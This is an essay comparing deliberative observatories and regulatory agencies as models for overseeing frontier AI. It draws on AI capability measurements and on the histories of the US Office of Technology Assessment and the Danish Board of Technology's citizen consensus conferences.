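# Deliberative Observatories and Regulatory Agencies as Models for Frontier AI Oversight

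## What observatories and regulators are, and why speed matters

Public oversight of a new technology usually falls to two kinds of institution. Regulatory agencies are public bodies with legal power to set or apply standards and to penalise those who break them. Deliberative observatories are standing bodies that gather evidence and views on a technology and keep public discussion of it going, but cannot enforce anything. People debating how to oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) borrow from both. Speed is a large part of the comparison because frontier models change within months, while agencies and observatories have mostly worked on timescales of years.

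### What each produces, and by what authority

An observatory produces questions, evidence and recommendations. Ministers and companies can legally ignore its reports. An agency makes binding decisions, such as issuing rules, granting or refusing licences, and imposing fines. For example, if the US Food and Drug Administration refuses to approve a new drug, the company may not sell it, even with a good reply to the agency's reasoning.

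An agency gets its power from a statute that sets out what it may decide, and the courts hold it to those limits. It has strong powers within those limits but can do almost nothing outside them, even when its staff can see a problem coming. A drug regulator can ask whether a pill is safe and effective, but it has little authority to ask whether a society should want the pill.

No statute limits the questions an observatory can ask. It lacks legal power, so its influence comes from trust in its evidence, the range of people it has heard, and sometimes a legislature's request for its advice. The name comes from a 2018 proposal for a global observatory for gene editing, though bodies of this sort are decades older.

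Many bodies do some of the work of both an observatory and a regulator. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and can revoke their licences. In 2012 it also ran a public consultation on mitochondrial donation, a technique that produces a child with DNA from three people, and Parliament voted to allow it in 2015. Regulators elsewhere hold hearings and appoint panels of outside advisers. Combining the two roles probably has a drawback, since officials who may have to defend a decision in court have reason to be careful about speculating in public.

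### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, few people depend on it and changing its course is cheap, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify the change. By the time the effects are plain, firms, jobs, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

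Collingridge's book advises preferring choices that people can easily reverse when they turn out to be wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve this problem.

An observatory mainly addresses the ignorance in the dilemma, by trying to identify a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, whereas an agency mainly addresses the loss of control, by holding powers strong enough to change an established industry. Premarket approval, a rule that a product may not be sold until a regulator has judged the evidence for it, helps with both because it keeps the product from spreading and makes its maker pay for the research needed to fill the gaps in knowledge. But it only works if the regulator knows what evidence to demand, which is much easier for a new blood-pressure drug, when regulators have already reviewed dozens of them, than for a general-purpose model.

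The dilemma's severity also depends on how a technology is distributed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, though its customers may protest. Nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work.

The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than the technology it governs. It is separate from Collingridge's dilemma, which would remain even if legislatures could act overnight, because they still would not know what to do. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert devoted a 2011 book to the pacing problem, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant traced the problem to two causes. Many laws are written as if the technology will stay the same, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower.

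Some legal scholars think it is misleading to describe law as being in a race with technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), broke the supposed lag down into four problems: a new activity may need its own rule, an existing rule may be unclear when applied to it, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may no longer serve a purpose. Many laws have none of these problems when a new technology arrives. For example, a fraudulent letter is still fraud if a program writes it. Some of the delay is also deliberate. An agency will be slow if it has to publish a draft rule, answer comments on it and survive a challenge in court, but those steps protect people from bad rules.

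How quickly an agency can respond to frontier AI depends on which legal act the response requires. An agency can need years to write a rule but only days to issue an order under an existing one. The pacing problem is worst where a change in the technology calls for a new rule or a power that no statute yet grants.

### A capability shift, measured

A capability shift is a change in what AI models can do that happens within months and is large enough to alter the risks or the rules needed. In 2026, a test called ARC-AGI-3 provided an unusually clean measurement of fast change.

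The test consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. For each level a player completes, the scorers compare the number of actions it used with a human baseline, so a model that finishes but wastes many actions scores low. People can solve every game, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test in March, reported scores under 1% for frontier models.

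*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). AI scores on the test had risen from almost zero to 100% in about eight months.

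In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The adapted setup preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the near-perfect September result to this surrounding software, which engineers call a harness. That objection is fair for the last 37 points but does not apply to the first 62. People who use a model for serious work also wrap it in software that helps it remember.

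The spread in GPT-6 Astra's scores is a bigger problem for a regulator than its highest score. On the standard setup in September, the model scored 38.6% when testers set it to medium reasoning effort. A rule for "models scoring above 50%" would have applied to it or not depending on a setting.

Such abilities also spread beyond the companies that first show them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results of the foundation's open contest, released on December 4. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and anyone can download the winning programs and run them offline. Teams built these programs for the contest, so they are no substitute for a frontier model, but an overseer who watched only the largest laboratories would have missed them.

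ARC-AGI-3 tests models on puzzle games, so a score on it is at best indirect evidence about danger. Somebody still has to judge whether a jump like this one changes the risks or the rules needed. If an institution takes two years to decide, few people will still be using the model it assessed.

### How long a task can AI agents finish?

A second measure, the "time horizon," is closer to ordinary work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks it for AI agents, which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it, and an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

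In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as a high guess. By early March, a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on November 20. Its headline result, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, is that recent models finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

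The estimated time horizons are less reliable than their trend. Human times for the long tasks are mostly estimates, and even in March the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty about human times included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

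The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

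The sharpest criticism is that METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check, while most office work does not. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates built on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that, by OpenAI's own figures, its agents complete 46% of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. The task length at which agents succeed half the time on real work is therefore a few hours at most, a tenth of a work week or less.

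An overseer should choose between these figures according to the concern. The long horizons are more relevant to hacking, because an attacker can run an agent a hundred times, needs only one success, and can easily check whether an attempt worked. Naam's figures are the better guide to how soon AI will take over a research department.

The doubling time gives a rough estimate of the effect of delay. If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over a delay of *T* months. With *d* at 3.6, agents at the end of a two-year rulemaking would handle tasks about a hundred times as long as at the start. At the slower pace from 2019 through 2025, a doubling about every seven months, the factor is about eleven. Naam finds that the horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October, so even eleven may be too high for some purposes.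 An elevenfold increase would still be a large change to absorb while drafting one rule.

### Five questions for every case

The institutions examined here range from a congressional research office to an aviation regulator, and most never dealt with AI. To make them comparable, we ask the same five questions about each.

1. Who sets the agenda? A body that picks its own subjects can turn to a capability shift in the week it appears. One that waits for a legislator's request or a company's application cannot.

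2. Who may speak? Some bodies hear only accredited experts, and others seat lay citizens chosen by lot. The companies under discussion nearly always have the most staff to send. That is one road to regulatory capture, the state in which a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates.

3. What can the body compel? It may be able to demand documents, insist on tests, delay a product or stop it, or it may be able to do none of these. With frontier AI the best evidence sits inside a few companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) called for "informed public debate" about the most capable systems and gave some account of how the company's own researchers use them, but OpenAI chose what to release. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how far Anthropic's models speed up AI research.

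4. What is its response time? This is the time from a change in the technology to the institution's report, rule or order about it. The starting point is often arguable, since a laboratory may have a model for months before outsiders see it. Reports, rules and orders also need separate timing, because one body can be quick with one and very slow with another.

5. What happens when people in power ignore the body, or abolish it? A company that defies an agency can expect to meet it in court, provided the agency has the money and the nerve to sue. An observatory can only publish again. Abolishing an agency usually means repealing a statute and deciding what becomes of its rules, whereas an observatory can disappear with one line of a budget.

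## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small research agency inside the US Congress. It practised technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's likely effects to inform a legislature or the public. It could demand information but could not delay or stop anything. Congress created it in 1972 and defunded it in 1995. People who want Congress to have its own experts on frontier AI often start by proposing to revive it.

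### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s, many of the government's scientific advisers worked for the president, and when Congress voted on missiles and space flights, it relied largely on advice from the departments that wanted the money. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often took expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the Congressional Research Service's history of the office.

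Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman from Connecticut, began proposing a technology assessment agency in 1967. His bill went through at least five versions. According to *Science and Congress*, a 2004 history in The New Atlantis, distrust of the White House finally moved the bill forward. The Johnson administration had misled members about the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration was fighting them over missile defence, a supersonic airliner and the future of the Apollo programme.

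Some opponents expected the office to become an "Office of Technology Harassment". The management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco because, he argued, nobody can know the long-term effects of a new technology. That problem is half of Collingridge's dilemma. The office mostly avoided it by doing little long-range forecasting and working on questions that congressional committees were already considering.

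### From request to report

Most requests for Office of Technology Assessment studies came from a committee chair together with the committee's senior member from the other party. The 1972 act also let the office's governing body, the Technology Assessment Board, request a study, as could the director in consultation with the board. According to the office's own *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, staff checked whether they had the people to do the work and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. The director then took a proposal to the board, which made the final decision. The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and its chair alternated between the two chambers every two years.

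Once the board approved a study, the office appointed an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, seeking people who disagreed with one another. For a 1993 study of what it costs to develop a drug, the panel included economists, activists and drug company officials. A small staff team did most of the research and writing, with help from contractors and workshops. Outside reviewers criticised the draft, and the board reviewed every major study before release.

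The finished report set out policy options with their likely consequences and left the choice to Congress. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, recalled in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that only the first assessment made recommendations, and that the office seems to have decided this was a mistake. Some members found the options frustrating and wanted to be told what to do. But the office answered to six members of Congress from each party, and it could hardly have kept the support of all twelve if it had recommended policies that one party opposed.

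The office had unusual legal powers for an advisory body. Executive agencies had to give it information on request, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, though it never did. Blair explained that many board members chaired the committees that oversaw the agencies, so a call from one of them was usually enough. The act also barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so it depended on other people's data.

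The office's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, about $33 million in 2019 dollars. From 1985 the law capped its staff at 143, not counting contractors. It produced about 750 publications in total, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. In its mature years it published 20 to 30 reports a year at around $500,000 per project, and a typical report took 18 to 24 months.

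The office's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to give it an agenda of its own. He asked more than 5,000 outsiders what it should study and drew up a list of large, forward-looking subjects such as water supply, food supply and population growth. The committee chairs on the board saw the list as competition for their own requests, Blair said, and Senator Orrin Hatch objected to the population study because it discussed contraception. Peterson left in early 1979. His successor, John Gibbons, looked for ways to anticipate what committees would want next, but the board kept control of what the office studied. As a result, although Congress had set up the office to give early warnings, it usually had to wait until a powerful member was already worried about a problem.

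### How far the public took part

The office drew mainly on experts and organised interests. Houghton (1995), a Republican member of its board, wrote in the tribute *In Memoriam* that it had as many as 1,500 outside advisers in some years, most of them from universities, industry, government and campaign groups. It involved ordinary people only occasionally. Nearly 15,000 people took part in some way in a study of offshore energy that began in 1975, and the office later consulted about 800 African farmers and herders for an evaluation of a US aid foundation.

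Former staff disagree about how open this was. One called it "outrageous" to charge that the office left citizens out. Another, Fred Wood, said that public participation was a founding principle, but that it meant participation by representatives of organised groups and could still be unbalanced. Wood's description fits the office's panels better. A trade union official and a chemical company's lawyer can represent two sides of a dispute, but neither can report what people with no stake in it would think after studying it for a few days. The office never had a regular way to find that out, though some of the European bodies modelled on it later added panels of lay citizens.

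The public could at least read the results. The government printer sold 48,000 copies of the office's reports in 1980 alone.

### The lie detector

In 1983 a congressional committee asked the office whether polygraph tests work. Employers and government agencies were using the machines to screen staff, and the scientific literature was in dispute. The office's staff reviewed existing laboratory and field studies instead of running experiments, and they separated two uses that people tended to confuse. In criminal investigations, where an examiner asks a suspect about a specific event, the polygraph detected deception better than chance but with significant error rates. They found no scientific validity for screening employees, where there is no such event to ask about.

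In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the test. The New Atlantis gives the office's findings substantial credit for the law, which closely matches them by restricting screening, the use that had no evidence behind it. But the evidence alone did not decide the policy. Congress exempted federal, state and local governments, although the evidence supported screening no more at intelligence agencies than at private companies. The law also came five years after the request, and Congress was responsible for most of that delay.

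In 1994 the office reviewed a plan by the Social Security Administration to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. It judged the upgrade sound but found that the agency had not thought enough about how it would use them. Congress drew on the report's options and saved several hundred million dollars, more than ten times the office's annual budget.

### The missile shield

The office made the most enemies with its reports on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In April 1984 it published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became secretary of defence. Carter examined whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could shoot down Soviet missiles, and concluded that the chance of a shield working as advertised was too remote to base national policy on.

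The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. Gibbons sent it to three outside analysts, who commended it, and he refused to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the three were already unsympathetic to missile defence, that government weapons experts disputed Carter's physics, and that the paper disclosed sensitive information. It accused part of the office of putting the goal of discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis.

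Carter's paper was easy to attack because it gave one man's analysis, without the office's usual advisory panel. The office published a fuller and more balanced report in 1985 and a third in 1988, which ran to about 900 pages in its classified version. In the third, the office found that the shield could stop at best "a modest fraction" of incoming missiles. These reports also angered Republicans. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted", while Democrats used it to argue for cutting the programme. A panel would have made Carter's paper easier to defend, but Republicans would probably have disliked it almost as much.

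The office already had a bad reputation to overcome. Daddario, its first director, resigned in 1977 amid reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, wanted the job for an aide. Daddario denied that anyone had forced him out. A Republican board member also quit that year, complaining of a "one-man operation". Board members had been placing their own staff in the office until Peterson ended the practice during his short term. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) notes that by 1988 an Associated Press headline was calling the office a "nonpartisan player".

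### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 election after promising to cut Congress's own spending. Their draft budget for 1996 gave the office nothing. Amo Houghton, the board member who later wrote the tribute, proposed instead moving it into the Congressional Research Service and cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reports that House members backed Houghton's version by 228 to 201, then rejected the amendment that now contained it by 214 to 213. Democrats protested that the presiding officers had ignored two members who were trying to vote. House leaders annulled the result, and members then voted 220 to 204 for the money. The Congressional Research Service's history records that the transfer failed, but that is true only of the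 annulled vote.

In July, however, the Senate voted 54 to 45 against a similar attempt to save the office, as AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) reported. A committee of members from both chambers met to settle the difference and agreed to abolish the office, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The office closed on September 29, 1995.

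The official reason for abolishing the office was to cut the budget, but this explanation is weak because the office cost only about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Vic Fazio, a Democrat on the spending subcommittee, pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million under its limit, which was more than the office's whole budget. Blair argues more convincingly that the new majority wanted to be able to say it had abolished an entire agency, and this was the easiest one to abolish. The auditors at what was then the General Accounting Office lost hundreds of staff in the same years, but those cuts did not let the majority make that claim.

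Ron Packard, who managed the House bill, argued that other agencies did the same work as the office. Some of them did study science and technology, but hardly anyone produced assessments to replace the office's. The General Accounting Office began a trial technology assessment only after Congress told it to in 2001.

The complaint about slow reports has more merit. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said that too many reports arrived well after Congress had decided, and the board had told the last director, Roger Herdman, to speed up. Julie Gorte, a former staff member, answered that the office worked on "termites in the basement" problems, where two years hardly matter, and left urgent ones to others. That was a fair defence for studies of nuclear waste, but it would be a poor one for frontier AI. Slowness does not explain the closure, though, because the House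 committee that cut the funding suggested relying partly on the National Academy of Sciences, whose studies regularly took longer.

Perceived partisanship is harder to dismiss as a cause of the closure. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, called the office a bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats", and Senate Republicans had formally backed abolishing it. The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans privately thought it too liberal to keep funding. But some Republicans defended it. Hatch, who had fought Peterson over the population study, co-sponsored the Senate effort to save it. Blair, who worked there during the missile dispute, doubts that the old grievance was the main cause and points to the office's lack of contact with ordinary members of both parties. The office served committee chairs, and after the heavy turnover of the early 1990s many ordinary members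 did not know what it was.

The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar argument when it attributes the closure to lack of demand. That is about right for individual members, though the office was serving between 30 and 60 committees and subcommittees a year. The House vote also shows that a majority there would continue the office's work if asked directly. But the office lacked supporters who would make sacrifices to save it. After the two chambers' negotiators dropped it, saving it meant voting down a $2.2 billion bill that funded Congress itself, and almost nobody would do that for a $15 million item. The leaders chose this agency because they were suspicious of it and wanted a symbolic cut, and they succeeded because its support was weak.

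### What the auditors took over

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but it gave part of the office's work to the General Accounting Office, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004. In 2001, Congress set aside up to $500,000 for one pilot study. GAO chose to study fingerprint readers and other biometric technology for border control, and published its report in November 2002, five months after the deadline. From then until April 2020, it published 16 technology assessments. OTA published more reports than that in a single productive year, although the two counts do not cover exactly the same kinds of document. In 2019, GAO set up a science and technology team with 49 staff and plans for up to 140.

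GAO has published steadily on AI. GAO (2025) found that uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The report came out in July 2025, when its newest figures were already at least six months old. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, examined how agencies had bought AI through September 2025. Both reports are about how the government uses AI, a natural subject for an auditor.

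The time from request to report is clearest for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Defense Department keeps its AI use responsible. A Senate committee asked for it in a 2024 report, and GAO published it on October 14, 2026, at least 21 months later. Over that time, AI agents' time horizons would grow eightfold at the slower pace given earlier and more than fiftyfold at the 2026 pace. The delay matters less for this review than that growth would imply, because much of the review concerns staffing and which officials should meet and how often, problems that don't go out of date as quickly.

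GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on November 20, is much closer to what the old office did. The team reviewed literature, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. It then offered 16 policy options to choose from, including requiring human approval for consequential actions by AI security tools and building more places to test them. The evidence was fairly recent. One example, a set of AI agents that an attacker used to test malicious software against security products, dates from June 2026. The experts also told GAO that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. Their meeting answers at least part of Blair's earlier complaint that GAO's assessments lack the old office's peer review and access to outside advisers.

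GAO can also work faster on a smaller scale. Its science team writes short briefings, including one on AI agents. A briefing like this helps a member of Congress who needs to know what an agent is, but it cannot establish whether the latest model is more dangerous than the one before.

### Attempts to bring it back

Because the 1972 act is still law, Congress could in principle reopen the office by funding it. Congress would then have to appoint a new board, which would hire a director. The old limits would also return, including the ban on running test facilities, so the office would have to contract out any testing of AI models.

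Members of Congress have tried many times to revive the office. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against a plan by Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, to rebuild some of the lost capacity, according to AIP's *Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported two closer defeats, 236 to 191 in 2017 and 217 to 195 in 2018, when supporters were asking for only $2.5 million. In 2019 the House, by then under Democratic control, passed $6 million for the office, but the final budget left it out. A study that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration, published the same year, did not consider reopening the office because Congress seemed to have given the job to GAO. One of its panel members, Michael McCord, doubted that Congress would sustain something it had declined to do for 25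 years.

AI has revived the idea of restoring the OTA. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) and *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) both called for a new office this autumn. In late October, four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, introduced a bill to rebuild the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Unlike other AI bills before Congress, the bill would place no duties on AI companies. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and might draw its staff from scientists and engineers on leave from their jobs for up to a year.

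The two-week deadline addresses the complaint about slow reports, and members with questions about a new model would notice the difference. But it leaves no time for the panels and outside reviews that earned the old office its reputation, and people who stay a year would leave at about the time they had learned how Congress works. Giving a good answer in two weeks requires slower research beforehand. After the old office's first report on clean air, for example, its staff could quickly model for committees how a clause in a bill would affect a particular state. The new office would need permanent experts who follow AI continuously, but the bill specifies no money to pay them. The most recent request was $6 million, less than a fifth of the old office's final full-year budget after adjusting for inflation. The sponsors introduced the bill when Congress had about two months left in its session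 to pass it.

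## The Danish Board of Technology and its citizen panels

The Danish Board of Technology was a small public body that assessed new technologies for Denmark's parliament and organised public debate about them. It operated under two successive laws from 1986 to 2012, when a private foundation took over its work. Like the American office, it could not delay or stop anything, but it regularly involved ordinary citizens in its work. Its best-known method is the consensus conference, in which a small panel of lay citizens questions experts and writes a joint report.

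### A board for parliament and the public

The first bill for a technology board came before the Danish parliament in April 1984 (Folketinget, 1984). Its sponsor, Lone Dybkjær of the centrist Social Liberals, introduced a new version in February 1985. The Social Democrats had just proposed a 15-member council under a ministry instead, with seats for unions, employers and researchers. The supporters agreed on one bill, and at its second reading a Social Democrat explained that the board would inform the parties and the public about new technology, including its drawbacks (Folketinget, 1985). The centre-right parties, then in government, opposed the board, so it began without the even split between parties that had protected the American office for two decades.

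The board started work in 1986 as a temporary body. EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices, lists three expectations for the board in its *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. The board was to spread knowledge about technology, give parliament ideas and assessments, and build on the action research of the 1970s, in which social scientists worked with the people they studied.

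At first a nine-member committee of parliament steered the board closely, while a minister appointed its members and answered for its spending. Members of several parties complained about this arrangement when Folketinget (1995) debated replacing it. One said there was too often doubt about who had the right to take the initiative. The new law made the board a self-governing institution. Its chair and ten other governors, none of whom could be members of parliament, chose the subjects and methods. Parliament and the government could suggest subjects, and the board reported to parliament once a year.

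Kjeld Rahbæk Møller, of the Socialist People's Party, thought this was a serious mistake. He argued that the old board could link public debate with debate in parliament because it belonged to parliament and people saw it as neutral towards the ministries. The new board could choose its own subjects, a freedom Russell Peterson had wanted for the American office, but members of parliament had less of a stake in its survival.

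The law required the board to favour methods that brought individual members of the public directly into its assessments. It gave the board no power to demand documents or testimony. But the minister could demand any information from the board at any time, according to the text reprinted in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012).

### How a consensus conference works

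The board adapted the method from American medicine. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces it to the consensus development conference of 1977, at which a panel of experts assessed a medical technology. The Danes put lay people on the panel instead and had experts testify as witnesses.

To form a panel, the board sought volunteers, at first through newspaper advertisements and later by writing to a random sample of citizens. Panels have 12 to 16 members, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025). Since a group that small cannot be a statistical sample, the organisers aim for a range of ages, occupations and backgrounds when they choose from those who reply.

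The panel then prepares over two weekends. Members receive briefing material, learn the basics and decide which questions they want answered. Involve's *Consensus Conference*, a guide from a British charity that promotes public participation, stresses that the citizens define the key points of the debate. They also choose which experts to hear, usually starting from the organisers' list.

The conference itself is open to the public and lasts about three days. The experts answer the panel's questions, and the panel then cross-examines them and asks for clarification. Afterwards the members withdraw to write their report, often working late into the night. They look for positions they can hold in common rather than settling it by majority vote or bargaining, as Perko notes. On the last day they read the report aloud, and the experts may correct factual errors but not the panel's opinions.

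Finally, the board delivers the report to politicians and the press. A panel of 13 met in the parliament building from 29 October to 1 November 1993 to consider infertility treatment, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, from a 1995 conference on whether to allow gene therapy in Denmark, contains both the citizens' conclusions and the experts' papers, so readers could see what the panel had accepted or rejected.

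The panel works for three weekends, one of them long, but recruiting members, writing the briefing material and booking experts take months. The cost is modest. In 1989 a Danish medical conference of the American type, with experts on the panel, cost 300,000 to 350,000 kroner, about $50,000, before fees. A citizen conference needs two more weekends of food, lodging and staff, so it probably cost more. It can't often have come near the $500,000 that the American office spent on a typical project, because the board's whole state grant in 2011 was 10.5 million kroner, roughly 1.4 million euros.

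### Gene technology and the research budget

The first consensus conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Lars Klüver, who managed the project and later became the board's director, recalled in The Optimist Daily (2012) that lay people had little trouble understanding the technology and reached useful conclusions about its opportunities and risks.

At the time, parliament was considering a 500 million kroner biotechnology research programme that the education minister, Bertel Haarder, had proposed in November 1986. Parliament approved an amended version by 103 votes to 6 on 21 May 1987, on the understanding that the programme would not fund genetic manipulation of humans or higher animals (Folketinget, 1987). Accounts of the consensus conference often present this restriction as the conference's first success.

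The parliamentary record supports a weaker claim. The committee's report of 7 May, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), already contained the restriction. In the final debate two weeks later, Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists, arguing against the whole programme, said that the board had "just" held the conference. She said the participants had disagreed about gene technology but had all come away doubtful after hearing so many unanswered questions and so much confusion among researchers and industry representatives.

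Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat who supported the programme, gave a different reason for the restriction. She said that audiences at countless meetings around the country had been terrified by talk of fantasy animals, and that parliament had used the extra time to discuss the matter. Environmental campaigners had also written to the committee in March. The conference was probably one of several pressures on parliament, and it is hard to say whether the restriction would have been different without it.

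The restriction was also narrower than a ban. It applied only to funding from one programme, which researchers could still use for experiments on animal cells. Companies spending their own money could continue under the existing gene technology law.

Parliament also gave the board a larger role. The amended programme put it in charge of 3 million kroner for public information and technology assessment in 1987, and promised 6 million for 1988. This paid for scrutiny of the programme from the start, when changing course was still fairly easy, though a critic could call it a cheap way to calm the public while the research went ahead.

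### Influence on law and on debate

Other conferences have had much less visible effect. In May 2003 the board held one on environmental economics, which includes putting a price on nature. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) used it as a case study of whether such a forum can make expertise more democratic. No law or budget decision is known to have resulted from the conference. The subject may be part of the reason. In 1987 members of parliament were considering a bill and could amend it to reflect a doubt, whereas there is very little in a way of doing economics that a legislature can amend.

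Supporters could point to some later effects on law. Rahbæk Møller told parliament in 1995 that a well-known board hearing on mapping the human genome had led to legislation, though he did not name the law. He was one of the board's strongest defenders, and the legislation might have passed without the hearing.

The main study of the conferences' influence is *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998). Joss surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth and commissioned a representative poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. He concluded that citizen participation aids political decisions but does not replace them. A panel's report gives members of parliament arguments and some idea of what people will object to.

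The effect on public debate is easier to believe in, partly because an opponent vouched for it. Kim Behnke, whose Progress Party had voted against creating the board and later proposed abolishing it, said in 1995 that it had done an excellent job of bringing difficult technical subjects to the public. Rahbæk Møller went further and cited European surveys in which Danes had become more critical of technology and better informed about it than other Europeans, while keeping considerable trust in the authorities. The surveys can't show that the board caused this, and Denmark's tradition of adult education, which long predates the board, may explain as much.

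A panel's influence also depends on the country. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared consensus conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. Danish institutions actively include many groups in making policy, and a citizen panel there becomes part of that process. In France, officials used the panel more as a management tool, and in the United States it served mostly as a means of advocacy. A government that copies the Danish format of three weekends and a panel of 14 should not expect the same results.

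### Objections to the panels

The most obvious objection is that a dozen or so volunteers cannot speak for a country, particularly when most people would not give up three weekends to discuss gene therapy. Defenders reply that the panel shows what a varied group thinks after studying a subject, which an opinion poll cannot do. *Consensus Conferences*, published by newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that promotes citizen panels, adds that a consensus report makes advocates work harder to justify any policy that falls outside it. These are good reasons to value the panel as a source of arguments, but weaker reasons to trust its conclusions, because one panel cannot show whether a second would have reached the same ones.

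Critics also worry about framing. The citizens write their own questions, but the organisers choose the subject, prepare the briefing material and suggest the experts. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compared two 1998 events, a Swiss panel on electricity and a French one on genetically modified crops, and found that how democratic such an event is depends heavily on how the organisers first define the issue.

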